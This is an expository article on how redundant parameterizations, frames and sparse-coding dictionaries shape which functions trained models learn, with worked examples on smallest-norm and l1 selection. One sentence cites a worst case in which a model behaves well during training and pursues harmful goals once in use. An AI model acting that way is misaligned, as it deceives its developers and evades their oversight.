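# How redundant parameterizations create inductive biases: frames, sparse coding and what trained networks learn

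## Many parameter settings, one function

A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. During training, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples, and an algorithm, nearly always some version of gradient descent, changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The aim is generalization, meaning right answers on inputs outside the training set.

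Networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their examples, so a great many settings of the weights fit equally well. Many of those settings also compute exactly the same function. Researchers in learning theory do not yet know whether this duplication helps determine which function training finds, and so helps explain why networks generalize. The question grew out of older mathematics about representing signals with more building blocks than necessary.

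Here, "model" means a formula with its weights left open, and each setting of the weights gives one function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes a setting of the weights to the function the model computes. Expressivity is the set of functions this map can produce, and redundancy means that many settings produce the same function.

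Different parameter settings can give a network the same function. Consider a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, as does doubling the weights coming into a neuron and halving those going out. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in networks to transformations of this sort. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d independent scaling factors for a layer of d neurons. For 512 neurons, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits.

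The continuous part of the redundancy can be small. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, for nearly all ReLU architectures, the number of independent directions in which the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with 1,209,866 weights and 512 hidden neurons therefore loses only 512 dimensions at its least redundant settings. Other settings are much more redundant. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect. The paper also constructs settings with extra redundancy even where no neuron is superfluous.

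### What expressivity leaves open

A setting that fits every training example exactly is an interpolating solution. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such a fit guarantees little about accuracy on new data. They used CIFAR10, which has small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained ordinary image networks in the usual way. The accuracies below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guessing would score 10%.

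| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The training column matters here, since no network could do well on test images after learning random labels. A model flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels can also fit the true labels on the training images together with wrong labels on the test images. The same model therefore has one parameter setting that generalizes and another that scores perfectly on the training images but fails on the test images. Because the model can express both, its expressivity cannot explain why training found the one that generalizes.

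Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem that some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. The construction reduces each example to a single number, sorts these numbers, and places one neuron's threshold just below each of them. The first neuron then responds to every example, the next to all but the lowest, and so on, so the outgoing weights can be found one at a time. The cropped CIFAR10 images have 2,352 numbers each, so 122,352 weights are enough for any labelling of all 60,000 images.

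In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find that the random-label results count against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the model can express, because the same algorithm also reached functions that fit noise. Penalties in the loss do not seem to explain generalization either. With augmentation and weight decay, the Inception network scored 89.05%, only a few points better than without them.

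Language models can also memorize noise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-style models on random data and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers on random labels. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds the capacity, models memorize particular examples less and begin to generalize. They can then no longer fit the data exactly, but the parameters still have to be selected from settings with equally low loss.

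The same point follows from counting, without any network. Suppose a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and training reveals its value on m of them. The data don't constrain the outputs on the unseen inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and for any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these give each possible answer (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*). A learner that gives equal weight to every function that fits the data therefore assigns each answer probability 1/k on a new input, no matter how many examples it has seen. This is a simple form of the "no free lunch" theorems.

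Their example uses arithmetic modulo 19, where the numbers run from 0 to 18 and then wrap round. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit the data, with about 15 quintillion for each of the nineteen possible values of f(0). Most people would answer 0, because f(x) = x fits. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it gives f(0) = 9.

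A less expressive model helps less than one might hope. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, nineteen still fit the data, namely x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) for each c from 0 to 18. They give nineteen different answers at x = 0. Of the 361 straight lines, only f(x) = x fits, and it predicts 0 there. Ebtekar and colleagues consider another set of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the only one that fits predicts 9. Restricting expressivity can therefore leave a single function, but someone has to choose the right small set beforehand. Past experience alone does not supply that choice, since the same count applies to a series of learning problems as to a single one.

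Neural networks are among the least restrictive models. Universal approximation theorems establish that they can approximate more or less any function, and people often cite this as the reason neural networks work. Ebtekar and colleagues call this explanation misleading because Gaussian kernel methods and even histograms have the same property.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner end up with one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. Which solution it reaches matters for safety as well as test scores. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes among the worst cases a model that behaves as its developers want throughout training and pursues harmful goals once in use.

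### Nine settings for three functions

The no-free-lunch count includes each function once. Training searches through weights, however, and there some functions may turn up more often than others.

The smallest example has a single weight w, which may be −1, 0 or 1, and computes the function wx. Written directly, each value has one setting. Now write w as a product, w = u × v, where u and v may each be −1, 0 or 1. There are nine settings, with these values of w:

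| | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| u = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Five settings give 0, two give 1 and two give −1. The model computes the same three functions as before, so its expressivity is unchanged. But if a setting is picked uniformly at random, the probability of getting the zero function rises from 1/3 to 5/9.

The effect carries over to predictions. Suppose the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has two such weights, and the only training example maps the input (1, 1) to 0. Three functions fit, one with both weights zero and two with one weight 1 and the other −1. On the unseen input (1, 0), they give 0, 1 and −1. Guess and check draws settings at random until one fits the data. When the weights are written directly, each answer has probability one third, as in the no-free-lunch count. Factoring both weights gives the three functions 25, 4 and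 4 settings, so the answer is 0 with probability 25/33, or about 76%. All three functions fit the data equally well, so this bias comes from the factoring. It helps if the true weights are zero, but if they are 1 and −1, guess and check finds the right function only 12% of the time instead of 33%.

In the original table, the zero function has more settings than the others because either factor can be zero by itself and make the product zero. Redundancy alone, in this case having nine settings for three functions, doesn't create that preference. If we write the single weight directly and add a second parameter with three possible values and no effect on the output, there are again nine settings, but each function has three, so the preference disappears. The product form alone isn't enough either. If u can only be −1 or 1 while v keeps its three values, there are six settings, two for each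 function.

Let N(f) be the number of settings that compute f. A uniform draw among the settings that fit the data picks a fitting function f with probability N(f) divided by the total of N over all the fitting functions. If N is the same for every function, it cancels, and each fitting function is equally likely however large N is. Redundancy therefore creates a preference under such a draw only when it differs between functions. For example, every function whose 512 neurons all differ has the same 1,167-digit number of orderings, so the orderings favour none of these functions over another. Idle neurons, with their free incoming weights, are a more promising place to look for a preference.

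Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, note that linear maps cannot favour any output, because the inputs that lead to one output are a shifted copy of those that lead to any other. Every output therefore has the same redundancy. Valle Pérez and colleagues accordingly list redundancy and nonlinearity as separate conditions for a bias towards simple functions, since redundancy only allows some functions to be more probable than others and does not make them so.

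Even when a map sends many more inputs to some outputs than to others, it need not favour simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 binary digits by a random matrix of 1s and −1s and recorded only whether each resulting number was negative. The bias was very strong, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for over half of the inputs, yet an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity. When a map does favour simple outputs, some property of that particular map must explain it, and theorems on counting parameter settings are attempts to identify that property.

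### Smallest norm, largest volume, training path

A selection rule picks one parameter setting among those that fit the data. A uniform draw is one such rule. The smallest-norm rule picks the fitting setting whose parameters are smallest overall, measured for instance by the sum of their squares. The largest-volume rule favours the function whose settings fill the most parameter space, which is where random draws tend to land. The training-path rule picks the setting that gradient descent reaches from its starting point.

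Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models, gradient descent that starts from zero arrives at the smallest-norm solution. This is an example of implicit bias, a preference that comes from the training procedure without any penalty in the loss. Whether implicit bias explains why real networks generalize is disputed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the prevailing view as crediting the implicit bias of gradient descent. The rival "volume hypothesis" holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy most of the volume.

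Every selection rule depends on how the parameters are written. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a preference for small parameters applies to a particular parametrization, so the choice of parametrization is part of the inductive bias. For example, the size to keep small is u² + v² when w is written as uv, but w² when w is itself the parameter.

The same redundancy can also produce different preferences under different rules. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) studies the product w = uv, where u and v can be any real numbers, trained by gradient descent with random noise and a slight penalty on u² + v². The pairs with a given nonzero product lie on an infinitely long hyperbola. If the noise goes to zero first and the penalty afterwards, only the point with the smallest penalty on each hyperbola counts. At that point u² + v² = 2|w|,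 so the procedure selects the smallest |w| among the values that minimize the loss. If the noise stays and only the penalty goes to zero, the whole hyperbola counts. Its volume grows without limit, but at the same rate for every nonzero w, so there is no preference in the limit.

Counting favoured zero in the nine settings, unlike here, because those settings covered only a narrow range of u and v. If u and v are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, products close to 0.1 are about 2.7 times as likely as products close to 1. If the range is −100 to 100, the ratio drops to 1.25. The second limit is not always neutral either. When Portilheiro and colleagues replace the two numbers with two square matrices, keep the noise and remove the penalty, products close to low rank are still favoured. A low-rank matrix acts along fewer independent directions than its size allows.

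## Redundant frames and the smallest-norm choice

The simplest models with redundant parameters are linear ones, which add up fixed building blocks, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The central idea for understanding redundancy in these sums is the frame. Richard Duffin and Albert Schaeffer introduced it in 1952 while studying sums of waves whose frequencies need not be multiples of a single frequency.

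A basis has just enough vectors to build every vector in a space, and there is only one way to build each. In the plane, two vectors will do. A frame can have more. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei (2011), in *A Short Course on Frame Theory*, give the example of three vectors of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

g₁ = (0, 1), g₂ = (−√3/2, −1/2), g₃ = (√3/2, −1/2)

In general, vectors gₖ form a frame if there are two positive numbers A and B, the frame bounds, such that every vector x satisfies

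A‖x‖² ≤ Σₖ (x·gₖ)² ≤ B‖x‖².

Here ‖x‖² is the squared length of x, and x·gₖ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The lower bound ensures that the inner products determine x, because no direction is at right angles to every frame vector. The upper bound matters for infinite frames, where the sum could otherwise diverge. For the three vectors, A and B both equal 3/2. For example, if x = (0, 1), the inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and their squares add up to 3/2.

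Analysis maps a vector x to its list of inner products with the frame vectors gₖ. Synthesis maps a list of coefficients c to the vector c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃. This is the linear version of the parameter-function map, with the coefficients as parameters and the resulting vector as the function. Analysis followed by synthesis is the frame operator S, which in this example multiplies every vector by 3/2. Undoing S gives coefficients that rebuild x exactly, namely the inner products of x with the vectors S⁻¹gₖ, which make up the canonical dual frame. For x = (0, 1), these coefficients are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3).

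Other coefficients also give (0, 1). Since (0, 1) is g₁ itself, (1, 0, 0) is one choice, and (0, −1, −1) is another. The three frame vectors add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three coefficients changes nothing, and the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). The squared l2 norm of (2/3 + t, −1/3 + t, −1/3 + t) is 2/3 + 3t², which is smallest at t = 0, where the coefficients are the ones the canonical dual gives.

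The same holds for every frame, as Adcock and Huybrechs (2016) note in *Frames and numerical approximation*. The canonical coefficients are orthogonal to the null space, so by Pythagoras, adding any nonzero null-space vector makes them longer. If D is the matrix whose columns are the frame vectors, then S = DDᵀ and the smallest coefficients are c = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x, where Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of D. Minimizing the l1 norm would give (1, 0, 0) here instead.

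### Gradient descent from zero

A linear model computes f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₚφₚ(x), where the features φ are fixed functions of the input and training adjusts only the weights w. Each training example has a feature vector, the list of its p feature values. If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the data exactly.

Some weight vectors that fit the training data differ only by a change in the frame's null space, which leaves the function the same everywhere. Others differ by a change that leaves every training prediction the same but alters the function at unseen inputs. Both kinds of change belong to the null space of the training data, which contains every change of weights at right angles to all the training feature vectors.

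*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm fit. A step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's feature vector from the weights. Weights that start at zero are therefore always a weighted sum of training feature vectors, with no component in the null space of the data. Suppose they converge to a fit w. Any other fit is w + z, with z in that null space, and its squared norm is ‖w‖² + ‖z‖², so w has the smallest norm. *Fit without fear* (2021) makes the same argument for stochastic gradient descent, which uses only some of the examples at each step.

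Gradient descent ends at the fit nearest to its starting point, because no update changes the component of the initial weights that lies in the null space of the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that with a small penalty λ‖w‖², gradient descent converges from any start to within a distance of order λ of the smallest-norm fit. The proof also depends on the update rule, because optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, can move the weights out of the span of the training feature vectors.

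### What the rule costs each function

Choosing the smallest-norm weights also creates a preference among functions. Let R(f) be the smallest ‖w‖² among weight vectors that compute f. Gradient descent from zero then ends at the function with the lowest R among those that fit the data. For a frame, substituting the pseudoinverse formula into ‖c‖² gives R(f) = f·S⁻¹f, which lies between ‖f‖²/B and ‖f‖²/A.

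Another of Morgenshtern and Bölcskei's examples uses the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which have frame bounds A = 1 and B = 3. For a vector of length 1, the smallest possible squared norm of the coefficients is 1/3 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1). With only the first two vectors, it would be 1 in both directions. Adding the third vector reduces the squared norm needed along its own direction and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged.

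The trained function can also be written without the weights. Since w is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, the prediction at x is a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and

K(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φₚ(x)φₚ(x′).

K is the model's kernel, and fitting the labels determines the numbers a. The predictions depend on the features only through K, so two models with the same kernel make the same predictions after training from zero, even if one has ten weights and the other ten million.

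### One feature in nine copies

Suppose we fit the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to a single training example, the input (1, 1) with label 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit this example. Gradient descent from zero updates both weights equally, so each ends at 1/2 and the prediction at (1, 0) is 0.5.

Suppose the model has k copies of the first feature, each with its own weight. The function's w₁ is the sum of these k weights, so the model can still compute exactly the same functions. At the training input, all k + 1 weights multiply a 1, so they receive identical updates, stay equal, and stop when each is 1/(k + 1). The first feature then has total weight k/(k + 1). With nine copies, the prediction at (1, 0) is 0.9, and the prediction at (0, 1) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1.

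Splitting w₁ equally among the k copies minimizes the sum of their squared weights, which is then k(w₁/k)² = w₁²/k. So R = w₁²/k + w₂². With nine copies, a weight on the first feature adds a ninth as much to R as the same weight on the second, and the kernel is 9x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. If the labels come from x₁, the copies reduce the error at (1, 0) from 0.5 to 0.1, but if the labels come from x₂, the error rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

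The copies would make no difference under the largest-volume rule if weights could be any size. Both w₁ and w₂ depend linearly on the weights, so every pair of values would come from an equally large set of weights. The preference for x₁ comes from combining the duplicated feature with the smallest-norm rule.

For a linear model trained from zero, duplicating a feature has the same effect as scaling it up, so this preference can arise without redundancy. Replacing the nine copies of x₁ with a single feature 3x₁ gives the same kernel and the same prediction of 0.9. Nine copies of x₁/3 have the same kernel as a single x₁, and the prediction returns to 0.5.

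*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows how feature size affects polynomial fitting. It uses Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. In their usual form, the higher-degree polynomials are smaller on average over the interval from −1 to 1, so they need larger weights to contribute the same amount. A degree-10 term adds 21 times as much to the squared norm of the weights as a constant of the same average size. Gradient descent from zero therefore fits the data mostly with low degrees and uses high degrees for what remains.

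Lavie and colleagues then varied the scaling to strengthen or weaken this preference, and measured the test error summed over three target functions. With fewer polynomials than data points, the scaling had no effect because there was only one best fit. With more polynomials than data points, the scaling affected the error, although a wide range of scalings worked about equally well.

### When redundancy adds no preference

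If both features have nine copies, R = (w₁² + w₂²)/9. Every function's R is one ninth of its value without copies, so ranking the functions by R gives the same order, and the prediction at (1, 0) is 0.5 again.

A frame with A = B is called tight. The two limits on R(f) then coincide, so R(f) = ‖f‖²/A. In an ordinary basis of perpendicular unit vectors, R(f) is ‖f‖², so a tight frame only divides it by a constant, which cannot change which fitting function has the smallest R(f). The three vectors at 120 degrees form a tight frame, and R(f) = 2/3 for every vector of length 1. The frame (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) has the same amount of redundancy, with three vectors and a one-dimensional null space, but it adds a preference because R(f) for vectors of length 1 is three times as large in one direction as in another.

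A frame can give some directions many more coefficients than others without making the smallest-norm rule favor them. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei describe a frame that contains the first basis vector once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, with each of the k copies of the k-th vector divided by √k. The hundredth direction has a hundred coefficients and the first has one, but the scaling makes the frame tight with A = B = 1, so the smallest-norm rule favors neither.

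### Fourier features and their aliases

Using a tight frame still means minimizing the ordinary norm, which can select a poor solution. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The features are waves that complete 0, 1, 2, … up to d − 1 cycles between 0 and 1, and the training data are n evenly spaced points, with d a multiple of n. As functions on the whole interval, these waves are not redundant, because they are orthogonal to each other. At the n training points, however, they are d vectors in an n-dimensional space.

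A wave with n cycles completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring training points, so it has the same value at all of them. The same is true of waves with 2n, 3n and higher multiples of n cycles. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) defines exact aliases as distinct features that agree at every sampled point, possibly up to a constant multiple. Every wave here belongs to a group of d/n such aliases. They behave like the copies of x₁ during training but, unlike the copies, they can differ between the training points.

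Suppose the true function is the constant 1. The smallest-norm fit splits the weight equally among the constant and its aliases, so the constant's weight is n/d instead of 1. With n = 500 points and d = 11,000 waves, that weight is 1/22. The fitted function equals 1 at the training points but is close to 0 over most of the rest of the interval. Its mean squared error is 21/22, or about 0.95, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Muthukumar and colleagues call this loss of signal "bleeding".

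Label noise bleeds away in the same way, which reduces the error it causes. If the labels are pure noise with variance σ², a fit with only the first n waves has a mean squared error of σ². With all d waves, the error is σ²n/d, or about 0.045σ² in this example. The model still fits every noisy label exactly, but it does so with narrow spikes that add little error elsewhere. Muthukumar and colleagues also prove that, for random Gaussian features, no exact fit can make the error from noise shrink much faster than n/d.

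Scaling the features can protect the signal. If wave k is multiplied by sₖ, the constant keeps the fraction

s₀² / (s₀² + sₙ² + s₂ₙ² + …)

of its weight. This is k/(k + 1) from the duplicated feature in a more general form, since k copies have a combined squared scale of k. To keep 90% of the constant against 21 aliases with a scale of 1, s₀² has to be 189. The error on the noiseless constant then drops from 0.95 to about 0.01. The error from noise barely rises, from 0.045σ² to 0.047σ², because the other 499 groups still spread their noise evenly.

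Favouring too many groups would also keep the noise. The method works if the signal lies in a small part of the space, the scaling favours that part, and many other directions remain for the noise. These conditions must hold before training, because the features that the smallest-norm rule favours do not depend on the data.

Redundancy alone can provide this scaling. In another of their examples, the true function is again the constant 1, with ten noisy training labels, and every feature is 1 plus a small random variation. Each new feature is therefore nearly a copy of the constant, and test error fell as the number of features grew beyond ten. With independent Gaussian features and a signal confined to the first 500 of them, no direction had this advantage, and adding features pushed the error towards that of predicting zero. The survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021)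 notes that researchers have long known of this weakness in recovering signals. Whether more features helped or hurt therefore depended on which directions they allowed the model to fit with smaller coefficients.

### Which functions a computer can reach

Coefficient size also matters when the aim is only to approximate a known function, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Adcock and Huybrechs studied frames for this purpose, including an example that approximates functions on a short interval with waves that fit a longer one. These waves form a tight frame with A = B = 1. The null space is large because adding any function on the longer interval that is zero on the shorter one changes the coefficients but not the approximation on the shorter interval.

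A computer can use only finitely many of the waves, say N, and the good frame bounds do not survive the cut. Some combinations with coefficients of ordinary size now produce almost nothing on the short interval, so the best approximation may need enormous coefficients to make use of them. Adcock and Huybrechs computed the l2 norm of the coefficients for three functions:

| Function | N = 10 | N = 40 | N = 160 |
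|---|---|---|---|
| eᵗ | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| 1/(1 + 16t²) | 2.27 | 3.64 × 10⁴ | 1.13 × 10²² |
| \|t\|⁵ | 0.21 | 1.76 × 10⁴ | 6.09 × 10⁹¹ |

Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it cannot compute the last two approximations at N = 160. The exact smallest-norm coefficients would not help, because they correspond to extending the function by zero outside the short interval. This usually creates a jump, and sums of waves converge slowly to a function with a jump.

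Their solution is to discard the combinations that produce almost nothing, meaning those where coefficients of norm 1 give a function with squared norm below a threshold ε. They prove that the resulting error is at most

‖f − f_z‖ + √ε ‖z‖

for every list of N coefficients z, where f_z is the function that z produces. The method therefore does well on f whenever some list both approximates f closely and has a modest norm. In a frame, every function has such lists once N is large enough, and the error eventually falls to about √(ε/A)‖f‖ or below. Adcock and Huybrechs (2018), in *Frames and numerical approximation II*, improved this to order ε by using more samples than coefficients.

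Without the frame property, there is no such guarantee. The powers 1, t, t², … can approximate any continuous function on the interval [0, 1], and large collections of them are nearly redundant. But *Frame approximation with bounded coefficients* (2020) points out that most functions have no accurate approximation by powers with small coefficients, so the powers can't approximate them stably.

*Function approximation in numerically rank-deficient bases* (Herremans and Huybrechs, 2025) traces the limit to the rounding of the building blocks. This rounding adds an error of up to roughly the relative precision of the arithmetic times the norm of the coefficients. Two sets of building blocks that span the same functions in exact arithmetic can therefore differ in what they can approximate on a computer. Discarding the fragile directions also reduces the data needed. For waves on a shorter interval,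 the paper's theory indicates that the number of random samples sufficient for an accurate fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of waves, whereas the guarantee in exact arithmetic requires at least the square of the number of waves.

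## Overcomplete dictionaries and the sparse choice

The smallest-l2 rule usually gives some weight to every building block that overlaps with the signal. People who work with images and sound often want a description that uses only a few blocks. They call the collection of blocks a dictionary and each block an atom, and they call a list of coefficients sparse if few of them are nonzero. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the signal has dimensions. It allows many descriptions of every signal, and finding a sparse one takes a different selection rule.

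Sparse coding learns a dictionary suited to such descriptions. An early and influential example came from research on vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges and bars at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained similar patterns from photographs by choosing atoms φᵢ and coefficients aᵢ to minimize

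Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first sum, over the pixels of an image patch I, measures the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty with weight λ, where S(a) can be |a| or log(1 + a²). Of two lists of coefficients with the same sum of squares, the one concentrated on fewer entries has the lower penalty. For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients for the current atoms. Gradient descent then adjusts the atoms to lower the cost averaged over many patches.

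Olshausen and Field trained 192 randomly initialized atoms on 16 × 16 patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most atoms were short stripes, each with its own position, angle and scale. The stripes were due to the photographs. The same algorithm learned single pixels from artificial images made of a few bright pixels, and gratings from images made of a few gratings.

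Olshausen and Field's 192 atoms are fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but probably more than its independent dimensions, because Olshausen and Field had first filtered out the finest detail. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), estimate that similar filtering leaves about 100 dimensions. They argue that with more atoms than dimensions, the coefficients can change smoothly when the image shifts and need less precision, and fewer of them have to be nonzero. For example, an edge that falls between two atoms in a small dictionary needs both, but a larger dictionary may contain an atom that matches it.

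Olshausen and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary. With 100 atoms, they got the familiar stripes. With about ten times as many, and only 1% of the coefficients nonzero on average, the atoms were a mix of long ridges, round blobs and gratings. Both dictionaries can build every filtered patch, so the extra atoms changed what the algorithm learned but not which patches it could represent. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) found that dictionaries of about this size approximate images equally well with a lower l1 norm, but remove noise only modestly better.

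### Three atoms and two norms

Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, start from a fixed dictionary and choose the coefficients with the smallest l1 norm among those that rebuild the signal exactly. They call this basis pursuit.

A dictionary of three atoms in the plane is enough to see how it differs from the smallest-l2 rule. Take (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and let the signal be (1, 1). Every exact description has coefficients (1 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t) for some number t. Three of them are:

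| Coefficients | l2 norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.414 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 1 | 1.707 |
| (0, 0, 1.414) | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The second row has the smallest l2 norm of all the exact descriptions, and it uses every atom. The third has the smallest l1 norm and uses only one. As t rises from 0, the l1 norm falls linearly as 2 − 0.414t until the first two coefficients reach zero at t = 1.414. Beyond that they turn negative and the norm rises, so the minimum is at the kink. The squared l2 norm is 2 − 2.828t + 2t², a smooth curve with its minimum at t = 0.707, where no coefficient is zero.

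The lists with l1 norm up to r form an octahedron with its corners on the coordinate axes. As r grows from zero, the octahedron first touches the line of exact descriptions at the corner (0, 0, 1.414). Points on the octahedron's corners and edges have some coefficients equal to zero. The lists with l2 norm up to r form a ball, which has no corners, and the point where it first touches the line usually has no zero coefficients.

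The same reasoning limits the number of nonzero coefficients in any dictionary. Suppose the signal has n numbers and a description with the smallest l1 norm uses more than n atoms. Those atoms are linearly dependent, so we can move their coefficients in some direction without changing the signal. As long as no coefficient changes sign, the l1 norm varies linearly along this direction. Its slope must be zero at a minimum, since otherwise a step one way or the other would lower the norm. We can therefore keep moving without changing the norm until one coefficient reaches zero, and repeat until at most n coefficients are nonzero.

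That limit can still be high. In their largest problems, Chen and colleagues had signals of 8,192 numbers and a dictionary of 106,496 atoms, so the limit was 8,192 nonzero coefficients, but basis pursuit often found solutions with far fewer. One test signal, Carbon, was the sum of six atoms, four of them close neighbours in time and frequency. The smallest-l2 rule used every atom that overlapped with any of the six, while basis pursuit recovered exactly the original six.

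They also tried matching pursuit, which builds a description one atom at a time, choosing the atom that best matches what remains of the signal. On Carbon it made mistakes among the four close neighbours. On another signal, the sum of two cosines with nearly equal frequencies, it began with a frequency between the two and spent later steps correcting the error. Basis pursuit separated the two frequencies. A refined version of matching pursuit, which recomputes all the coefficients after each addition, can also go wrong. Chen constructed a signal from ten atoms in a dictionary of 1,024, and the refined version selects all the other 1,014 atoms before any of those ten. All three methods had the same dictionary and could have expressed the right answer.

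Each norm also corresponds to an assumption about typical coefficients. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, show that minimizing squared error plus an l1 penalty gives the most probable coefficients if they follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variances, the most probable exact description is the one with the smallest l2 norm. This l2 solution is a linear function of the signal, while the l1 solution is nonlinear because the atoms it uses depend on the signal.

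### What copies do to each norm

Choosing the solution with the smallest l2 norm favours a duplicated feature, but choosing the one with the smallest l1 norm does not. Nine weights of w/9 have the same l1 norm as one weight of w, but only a third of its l2 norm.

The earlier training example, the input (1, 1) with label 1, is a poor test because the l1 norm leaves a tie. Any two nonnegative weights that add up to 1 have the same l1 norm. Suppose instead that the input is (2, 1) and the label is 2, so that a fit requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The total weights on the two features are then:

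| Features | Smallest l2: w₁, w₂ | Smallest l1: w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each | 0.80, 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| One copy of x₁, nine of x₂ | 0.31, 1.38 | 1, 0 |

The copies reverse the smallest-l2 preference but leave the l1 choice unchanged. Both columns have the same redundancy, so whether it creates a preference depends on the selection rule. Gradient descent from zero on these weights produces the results in the l2 column.

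The l1 choice depends on the scale of a feature but not on the number of copies. Nine copies of x₂ are equivalent to a single feature 3x₂ under the smallest-l2 rule, but not under l1. With 3x₂, a weight of 2/3 fits the example, and its l1 norm is lower than the 1 needed for x₁, so the l1 choice switches to the second feature.

Some new atoms leave the smallest l1 norm needed to describe each signal unchanged, even when they aren't copies of existing atoms. The signals that can be described with an l1 norm of 1 or less fill the convex hull of the atoms and their negatives, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), this is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). A new atom reduces the l1 norm needed for some signal only if it lies outside the existing hull, as (1, 1)/√2 does. Adding (0.4, 0.4), which lies inside the diamond, has no effect. Under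 the smallest-l2 rule, every nonzero new atom reduces the l2 norm needed for some signals, because it adds to the frame operator DDᵀ.

The atom (0.4, 0.4) also shows that the smallest l1 norm need not give the sparsest description. We can build the signal (0.4, 0.4) from that atom alone with a coefficient of 1, or from the other two atoms with coefficients of 0.4 each, which total 0.8. Minimizing the l1 norm therefore selects two atoms, even though one is enough.

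### When the smallest l1 norm finds the sparsest description

When a dictionary contains copies of an atom, their coefficients are ambiguous because the data cannot determine which copy should get the weight. More generally, a sparse description is informative about how a signal arose only if no other description is equally sparse.

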